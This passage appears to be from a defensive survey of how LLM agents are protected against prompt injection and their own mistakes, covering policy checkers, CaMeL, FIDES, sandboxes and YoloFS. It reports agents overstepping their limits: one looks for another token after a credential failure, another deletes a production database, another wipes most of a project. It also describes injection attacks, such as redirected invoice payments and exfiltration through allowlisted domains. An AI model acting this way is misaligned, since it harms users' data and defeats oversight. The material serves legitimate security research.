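Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so an incomplete policy usually prevents useful work. AgentSpec's rules describe dangerous actions and let everything else through, so a missing rule can lead to harm. Having a model write the rules is therefore riskier with AgentSpec than with Progent.

Hand-written AgentSpec rules prevented every hazardous task in a test with simulated household robots, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules from a description of the robot, a few sample rules and 25 example tasks. These rules caught 70.96% of the hazards (recall), and 95.56% of their interventions were correct (precision). The paper is inconsistent, because a results table gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases caught.

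The rules written by o1 did better on code, where they caught 87.26% of the risky cases, than on driving, where they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A newer model would probably write better rules than o1, which dates from 2024, but it would still have to cover each danger in advance from a limited set of examples.

### Too many tools, and tools that look alike

A long list of tools gives an agent more ways to make a wrong call, and the tool descriptions take up context. A harness can reduce both problems by having a model choose the relevant tools before the task starts, then removing the rest.

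Li and colleagues tested a tool filter with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, which otherwise gives agents dozens of tools. The filter cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 7.6% and slightly raised the share of user tasks completed under attack, from 48.3% to 50.4%. The agent also used about 40% fewer tokens. But Shi and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, the filter reduced utility more than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks, because it can only remove a tool entirely or allow every use of it. Neither test separates wrong calls that agents made on their own from those that attackers caused, so they don't show how much a shorter tool list reduces agents' own mistakes.

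Tool descriptions can be as much of a problem as the number of tools. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, attack success fell to zero. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related measure, in which developers offer a directory of vetted tools and test others in a sandbox before giving them real data.

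Agents can also choose a legitimate tool that is more powerful than the task requires. ToolPrivBench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Sharma and colleagues, tests whether agents do this and whether they turn to a more powerful tool after a call fails. The agent at PocketOS did something similar when it hit a credential problem and looked for another token. Developers can prevent some of these choices by leaving out the general tool wherever a narrow one is enough.

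### Vague requests and permissions that build up

Scoping works best when the user's request contains the details that the policy needs. If the request is "Pay the attached invoice", the account and the amount come from a document that an attacker may have forged. Policies written from a compacted conversation can have the same weakness.

Li and colleagues selected six AgentDojo tasks whose real instructions were in an outside source, such as an email. GPT-4o mini completed 25.7% of them without a defence and 17.8% with DRIFT. The researchers also tested seven defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and all did poorly. Repeating the user's request and marking outside text left attack success above 35%, and most of the others blocked too much legitimate work.

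A clear request can also require broad access. To tidy a folder, an agent needs permission to delete files in it. A policy can keep the agent out of other folders, but it can't stop the agent from deleting the only copy of the production passwords along with the junk unless someone has listed the files to keep. Similarly, if a user asks for any suitable hotel, a planted message may steer the agent towards a particular one without causing a tool call that the policy forbids. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests because Progent isn't designed to stop them.

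Permissions can also build up over a session. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates might loosen its limits when a tool result contains hostile instructions. The check on expansions keeps this from happening unnoticed, but someone still has to refuse the harmful ones. The check also doesn't make approved permissions expire, so an agent that gets one extra tool for each of ten tasks could end the day with all ten unless later updates remove them. Users' standing rules to allow certain calls can build up in the same way.

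One solution is to clear the context and write a new policy for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent then loses what it learned earlier. The harness could instead keep the context and revoke each permission as soon as the agent has used it. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising, especially for riskier uses, but points out that it works poorly for recurring jobs. An agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would need the same approval each time. A permanent credential that can only read the inbox and edit the calendar may be more practical there.

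## Architectures that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

An agent that updates a calendar from the inbox has to read text that strangers wrote. A narrow credential limits the harm a planted instruction can do, but the instruction can still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes. Developers can prevent this by dividing the work between several models and ordinary code, so that the model that reads the email doesn't choose the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases such designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that can harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's answers need limits too, since a link in an answer can carry private data to whoever runs the website.

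The bluntest way to apply this principle is the "fence" in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026). It revokes every tool that an injection might make the agent call, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. In one version, the agent gets the tools back only in a new session. An agent restricted this way could read a supplier's invoice but not pay it. The designs below try to let the agent do both.

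### Two checks on an agent's abilities

Not every agent needs a special architecture. An agent is open to data theft when it has all three of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, a combination Willison (2025) calls the lethal trifecta in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

The trifecta is about stolen data, but an attacker who wants a fraudulent payment doesn't need to steal any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more cases. It allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

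- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

The rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), aims only to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection until research makes it possible to detect and refuse it reliably. An accompanying diagram overstates the protection by labeling every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts to a public page could still post whatever a stranger tells it to.

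An agent that reads supplier emails and pays invoices has all three properties, as does Meta's example of a bot that summarises new mail, reads the existing inbox and sends replies. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* says such agents should work under supervision, for example with a person approving their actions. The alternative is to split the properties between components, so that the model reading the email has no control over payments.

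### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this, and each takes away some of the agent's freedom.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates the user's request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password.

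An agent that uses plan-then-execute writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Tool results can fill in the details of those calls but can't add new ones. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can change the body of that email, but it can't change the recipient or add a second email.

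Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers. For example, an agent might look for this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. Text planted in a malicious file could cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent handles the other files. An attacker could get the same result by writing a fake invoice. The second step is safe only if no planted text reaches it, so a model that writes the email to accounts must not read the files.

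Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. When it needs something from an email, it calls a quarantined model that can read the email but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model handles only the variable's name. When the privileged model passes that name to a tool, the software fills in the stored value as the call runs.

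Code-then-execute takes this further by having the privileged model write a complete program for the task, including any calls to quarantined models.

Context minimisation defends against attacks in the user's message, whether a malicious user wrote them or an honest user pasted text containing them. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the customer's message from the context. The model writes its reply from the query results, without the instruction in its context.

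### One invoice under four patterns

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from Northgate Printing. An attacker has planted a line in an email that seems to come from Northgate, giving a new account number and telling the agent to pay a late fee there too. An ordinary agent that follows the line sends both the invoice payment and the fee to the attacker. The table shows one way to do the job under each of four patterns.

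| Pattern | How the agent pays the invoice | What the planted line can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses a ready-made action, "pay this supplier's open invoice". Ordinary code takes the account and amount from the company's accounting system. | Nothing, because no model reads the email |
| Plan-then-execute | The plan is to search the inbox and make one payment. The model fills in the account and amount after reading the email. | The account and amount of that payment |
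| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only an invoice number. Ordinary code finds the account and amount in the accounting system. | Which open invoice the agent pays, if any |
| Dual model | A quarantined model puts the account and amount into variables, and the privileged model passes them to one payment. | The account and amount, which the privileged model never sees |

All four prevent the late fee because none allows a second payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* analyses a similar bill from AgentDojo. An ordinary agent pays the attacker first and then the bill, while a plan with a single payment command allows at most one payment. A list of approved accounts would be weaker in one respect, because an injection could still make the agent pay an approved supplier twice.

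Plan-then-execute and the dual model don't stop the attacker from redirecting the one payment. The other two designs do, but only because the company already has the invoice and the supplier's account in its records. If the account number appears only in the email, restricting the order of steps can't show whether the number is genuine.

### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind noticed the same weakness in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to that address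 without reading the notes.

The DeepMind system, CaMeL, uses code-then-execute and adds a record of where each value came from. For the invoice task, the program might look like this:

```python
email = find_latest_email(supplier="Northgate Printing")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the invoice number, amount and account", email)
send_payment(
    recipient=invoice.account,
    amount=invoice.amount,
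    reference=invoice.number)
```

It would run as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, in a restricted version of Python. It hasn't read any email, so no email can have influenced the choice of steps.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. When it fetches the email, it attaches tags to the text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these tags, which the developers call capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it.
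3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the number, amount and account. The interpreter tags all three as derived from the email.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy here would require the account to come from the user or the company's supplier register. This account came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user to approve it.

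If the program took the account from the supplier register instead, the payment would pass this check, and the planted line could affect only the amount and the reference. The company could add a policy that compares the amount with the original order. None of these checks requires the system to recognise the email as an attack.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar program that sends a message to an address found in an email. An instruction planted in that email can't change the message's subject or body, because the program fixed them in advance. The address still carries its "untrusted" label when it reaches the recipient field, where a policy can check it.

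The tags that record who may read a value protect secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that uses the plain dual-model pattern to answer an email and also has access to private notes. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the agent then sends. With tags like CaMeL's, any reply that draws on the notes is marked private and never sent. The paper proves that this protection works whatever the quarantined model does. The proof no longer holds if the attacker can see the arguments of refused tool calls, which can contain the secret, but revealing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

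Tags can also miss information that a program reveals through its choices. If a program replies "yes" when a bank balance is above 10,000 euros and "no" otherwise, the reply reveals information about the balance even though neither word comes from it. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general type against their own system, one using an indirect dependency and the other using an error that the attacker could trigger.

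### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. The paper also reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The threat model assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. It also excludes attacks that change only text, such as a planted line that produces a misleading summary.

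*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, predicts that the loss of utility will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The evidence so far doesn't support this. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the utility of the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 by about 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for o3. The two tests may have used different policies, so they don't show that the loss grows as models get better.

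Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen against prompt injection, but he is nervous about asking users to think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and writes that he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

Splitting the work between models can also keep the company that provides the larger model from seeing the user's emails. Extracting an account number is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model, which reads the emails, can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

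### Labels in FIDES

A CaMeL program is complete before the agent has read anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that instead keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. FIDES attaches two labels to all data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

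When the agent derives a value z from two others, x and y, FIDES combines their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both of the labels being combined. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. When labels list who may read the data, the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES can't trace which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything the model read.

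Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may run only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data.

The second rule alone doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send a message, but it ensures the message can't carry data to anyone who isn't allowed to see it.

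These rules would stop most useful work in an ordinary agent, because a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted and the harness then blocks every later payment. FIDES therefore puts untrusted parts of a tool result into variables and shows the model only their names, as in the dual-model pattern. The model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the variable's content, but the context then becomes untrusted.

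Some tasks require the agent to learn something from the email before choosing the next step. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The agent has a quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the agent has the quarantined model put the date, time and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool.

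The yes or no is also untrusted, because it depends on the emails. FIDES can record how much information an answer may carry, so a policy can make an exception for a single bit. An attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit, but can still choose its value. In this example, an attacker who causes a "yes" gets a meeting added to the calendar, with details taken from the attacker's email.

### How FIDES did in tests

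Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the benchmark's most effective standard attack. They left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which most of the tasks didn't need. Without policy checks, the attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks, it never succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables mainly helped the agent complete tasks while the checks were on.

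These counts leave out cases that AgentDojo's scoring counted as successful attacks but the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. With the checks on, AgentDojo's own scoring gave three successes against FIDES. The labels also suited the benchmark unusually well, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attacks will use. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

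The policies in these tests were also looser than the payment rule above because they did not check the arguments of a call, so a forged account number that stayed inside a variable could pass. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy can also require trusted arguments, but an agent could then no longer pay an account it found in an email.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without any attack. The last column is the simple average of the four settings.

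| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With GPT-4o, the loss of utility is 34 percentage points, though Costa and colleagues describe it as modest. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 made better use of the variables. FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Each call to the quarantined model adds time and tokens, but the paper gives no overall figure for this overhead.

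Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent. The labels permitted at least one questionable action. A user had asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent looked at the amounts, which were trusted, decided that a large one was suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. FIDES allowed the change because nothing untrusted had influenced it.

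### A first test against an adaptive attacker

The zero attack success rates for CaMeL and FIDES were measured with fixed attacks, as were the low rates for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, published a small adaptive test of Progent, the policy checker that has a language model write its rules and enforces them outside the model. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

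The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the same model wrote Progent's policies. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the part of Progent that depends on a model by presenting the attacker's action as a routine step, so that the model would add it to the list of permitted calls.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
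|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one, so Progent's protection held. But the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks with Progent, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to the model. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of utility with GPT-4o, so a small model seems to be a poor choice for writing policies.

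The security result is weaker than it looks. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording, meant to fool the policy writer, also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. If so, the low score partly reflects a poor attack. The workspace result does not show whether Progent works, because the small model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence. The researchers also did not run an automated search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, or test an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted calls. They describe the work as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

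These defences should still hold up better than a detector, which an attacker can beat by finding a wording it misses. No wording can get past a fixed rule that payments may go only to accounts in the supplier register. An attacker would have to corrupt the register, find a mistake in the code or do harm within the rule, and nobody knows yet how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Fixed workflows and open-ended tasks

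The main objection to these architectures is that they suit jobs with known steps and fail when the agent has to decide what to do based on what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and they recommend building agents that can't do arbitrary tasks.

How much this matters depends on the job. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent finds. The sequence depended on the agent's findings in only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of those in Slack and banking. Paying a monthly invoice mostly follows fixed steps, whereas an agent fixing a bug has to read code and error messages before it can choose its next step.

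Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Defences that restrict actions either cost up to three times as much as an undefended agent on this benchmark or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks that depend on what the agent reads as the deepest open problem for this approach. When an email has to trigger an action, the system usually asks the user first, but the user may be deceived or tired of being asked.

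Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. A defended agent fails a task whenever a rule blocks a necessary call, while the undefended agent may do anything, as if a person had approved every step. They propose a measure that counts the approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

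In tests on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without asking. Labels alone raised the share to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It uses the same enforcement as FIDES but tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the content and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the content, which then counts as trusted. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

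With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). But endorsement also makes a single mistake more serious. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the email and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry it out without asking again. The experiments don't measure this risk because they assume that people approve only legitimate requests.

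Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent operates copies of GitLab and Reddit in a browser. Planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. However, the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so it had no reason to read the untrusted text. The result shows that protection can add almost no burden for simple tasks, but it doesn't resolve the objection about open-ended ones.

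Many deployed agents still rely on user approval for consequential actions. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot Chat runs read-only calls in Visual Studio Code without asking and requests approval for the rest, and OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask before consequential steps. Labels could remove the requests that exist only because an attacker might have influenced the action, but they can't replace those that catch an agent's own mistakes. If an agent misunderstands its user and tries to delete the wrong database, every label involved may still be "trusted".

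## Sandboxes, staged changes and undo

Developers can prepare for an agent's own mistakes, as well as for attacks, by limiting what its actions can affect and keeping a way to reverse them. Neither measure depends on recognising that an action is wrong. A sandbox contains the damage by isolating the agent and limiting which files and network addresses it can reach. Staged changes, snapshots and backups allow developers to repair the damage.

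### File and network limits in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex run shell commands on the user's machine and rely on the operating system to confine them. The limits also apply to every program a command starts, so a build script can't do more than the command that launched it.

Commands can only create, change or delete files in certain folders, called writable roots. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the current project folder and temporary folders as Codex's defaults. Claude Code has similar defaults, but only once the user turns on the sandbox. Users can add more roots. OpenAI (2026) describes a setup for its own staff that adds the whole `~/development` folder. This reduces the number of approval prompts but lets a session in one project change every other project stored there.

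Some paths inside a writable root stay read-only. Codex and Claude Code both protect the settings files that the harness loads, because a command that rewrote them might gain more access. Codex also protects the entire `.git` folder, which holds the project's history. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can run code or change settings, so its sandboxed commands can save new versions of the project but can also damage old ones.

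Codex gives commands no network access by default. Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed domains and normally asks the user when a command needs a new one. Claude Code's sandboxed traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each hostname against the user's rules. Codex can filter traffic in a similar way once a user enables network access. Its deny rules always override allow rules, so a rule denying files.example.com blocks requests to it even if another rule allows every subdomain of example.com. In Claude Code, a denied domain stays blocked even in the mode that skips approval prompts.

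### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

Suppose a planted instruction hijacks an agent that has file limits but no network limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. The agent could read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and send it to the attacker.

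If a sandbox restricts network access but not file access, the agent could add a line to a startup file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. That line would later run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

Developers can also keep secrets out of the sandbox. Codex's cloud version provides them while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token, and the proxy substitutes the token only in requests to approved hosts. The agent can then use the token without being able to read it.

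### Vendors' figures on approval prompts

A harness that enforces these limits doesn't need to ask permission for every command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that their most common reason for asking to leave the sandbox is that they need internet access.

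The vendors reported these figures about their own products. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the products have different rules about when to ask. They also measure convenience and don't show how much harm the sandboxes prevented.

### Harm through an allowed channel

A sandbox can work as designed and still let data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could access only the folders the user had chosen. Cowork needed to connect to Anthropic's API, so the API's domain was on its allowlist.

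An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain. Anthropic now has a proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine. The company concluded that an allowlist entry grants access to every function at a domain. For example, if PocketOS had allowed Railway's domain so that its agent could check on a deployment, the same entry would have permitted the request that deleted PocketOS's database.

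Large shared sites such as GitHub are especially risky to allow, because anyone can open an account there and receive data. Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname that a program gives and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program can sometimes reach a different host.

Users can themselves cause an agent to leak data. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude Code to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues that only file and network limits can reliably stop this, because the instruction came from the user. But those limits have to be strict. Under the sandbox's current defaults, the agent could still read the file, and in manual mode the deceived employee would decide whether to allow the connection. A fixed allowlist would block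 the connection without giving the employee that choice.

### Gaps in the configuration

A sandbox's settings can also leave it covering less than the user expects. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking a folder in the sandbox doesn't stop the agent from reading files there with the built-in reader. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, though an administrator can prevent it from starting in that case. In Codex, turning on network access without the domain filter gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

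Code can also run before the limits apply. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project before the user had said whether to trust the folder. In the simplest case, opening a downloaded repository was enough to trigger this, because the harness read the project's settings at startup and ran a command listed there. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

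Anthropic says that the standard isolation software in its products has been reliable and that the part that failed was the proxy it built itself. In 2026, misconfigured test environments also let agents reach real systems.

### What happened in 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without approval prompts. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. GitHub issues made up 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

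The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses not shown to cause harm. To define the categories, they labelled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. Many reports had more than one cause, so the counts below overlap.

| Where the failure lay | Reports | Most common problem |
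|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | The action did not match what the user wanted (130) |
| Harness | 218 | A guardrail failed (147) |
| User | 105 | The user had approved everything in advance (80) |

The most common guardrail failure, in 77 reports, was a rule that covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell. An agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could delete it with a shell command. Filters for forbidden commands had a similar weakness, because many commands can delete a file. A sandbox avoids both problems by limiting what a command can do, however it is written.

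Sandboxes still contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or building a project, and others allowed damage to files inside the sandbox. When a sandbox blocks a command, many harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user turned off a different safeguard, delete protection, so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

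Users often have a reasonable motive for loosening a sandbox's limits. Docker, a common tool for running applications, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database clients. In a forum thread called *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, the suggested workaround for blocked git commands was to return to Cursor's older list of approved commands. Allowing access to the one folder or domain a tool needs is usually safer than running the tool outside the sandbox. If Docker runs outside the sandbox, it has the user's full access, and the agent may be able to edit the file that controls what Docker does.

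Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. These figures don't show how often agents damage files in normal use. People are probably more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute.

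### Ways to keep an undo

The simplest precaution is a dry run, in which a program lists the changes it would make without making them. An agent could use one to check which files a clean-up command would delete. This works only if the program offers a dry run and reports its effects accurately, so an agent can't rely on it to check a script that may be malicious.

With staging, the agent works on a separate version of the data, and the original doesn't change until someone commits the result. A snapshot records the state at one moment so that the user or agent can return to it.

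Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The real share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because users can't report what they haven't noticed.

A backup also helps when damage is discovered late, provided the agent can't delete it with the same access it used on the original. Programmers often rely on git for this, but git doesn't record files the user has told it to ignore, which often include large files and files containing passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, that an agent may be able to delete. Codex makes this folder read-only, which protects the history but not the ignored files. A safer backup would be on another system, accessible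 only with a credential the agent never receives.

### How YoloFS stages an agent's work

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that combines staging, snapshots and access rules. It sits between the agent's commands and the user's real files. Suppose an agent builds a project that depends on a malicious package. The package's script tries to read the user's SSH key and change the terminal's startup file.

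1. The harness runs the build command inside YoloFS, so every attempt to open or change a file goes through it, whichever program makes the attempt.
2. When the script tries to read the SSH key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. If the user refuses or doesn't answer in time, the read fails.
3. When the script changes the startup file, YoloFS saves the new version separately. Later commands see the new version, but the real file stays the same.
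4. After the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of changed files and blocked reads.
5. If the agent recognises the problem, it can return to the previous snapshot and try a different package.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews all the remaining changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't do either.

Each answer can become a permanent rule for a file or folder, so the user doesn't have to write a full set of rules in advance. Subfolders inherit a folder's rule unless a more specific one applies. The agent can't change these rules.

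YoloFS records changes in a journal instead of copying the whole disk for each snapshot. To return to a snapshot, it replays the journal up to that point and skips the changes the agent has abandoned. It keeps the abandoned changes so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Staging changes adds little delay. Reading and writing a large staged file was about as fast as on an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

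### What the tests found

The first experiment had 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly damaged files. For example, a program meant to tidy the layout of code also deleted the code's documentation. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. Codex asked the user in all 11 because its sandbox had blocked the commands, but its prompts didn't reveal the damage.

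When Claude Code used YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be part of deployment. The real files were intact in all three tasks because nobody had committed the changes.

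Zhong and colleagues count these three as cases the user could correct, but they didn't test whether a person reviewing the changes would spot the problem. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short. A reviewer could more easily miss one bad deletion among thousands of changed files. The experiment also didn't include a hijacked agent. Such an agent might have no reason to undo the damage, but it still couldn't commit the changes.

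The second experiment measured how often agents interrupted the user during 112 simple file tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

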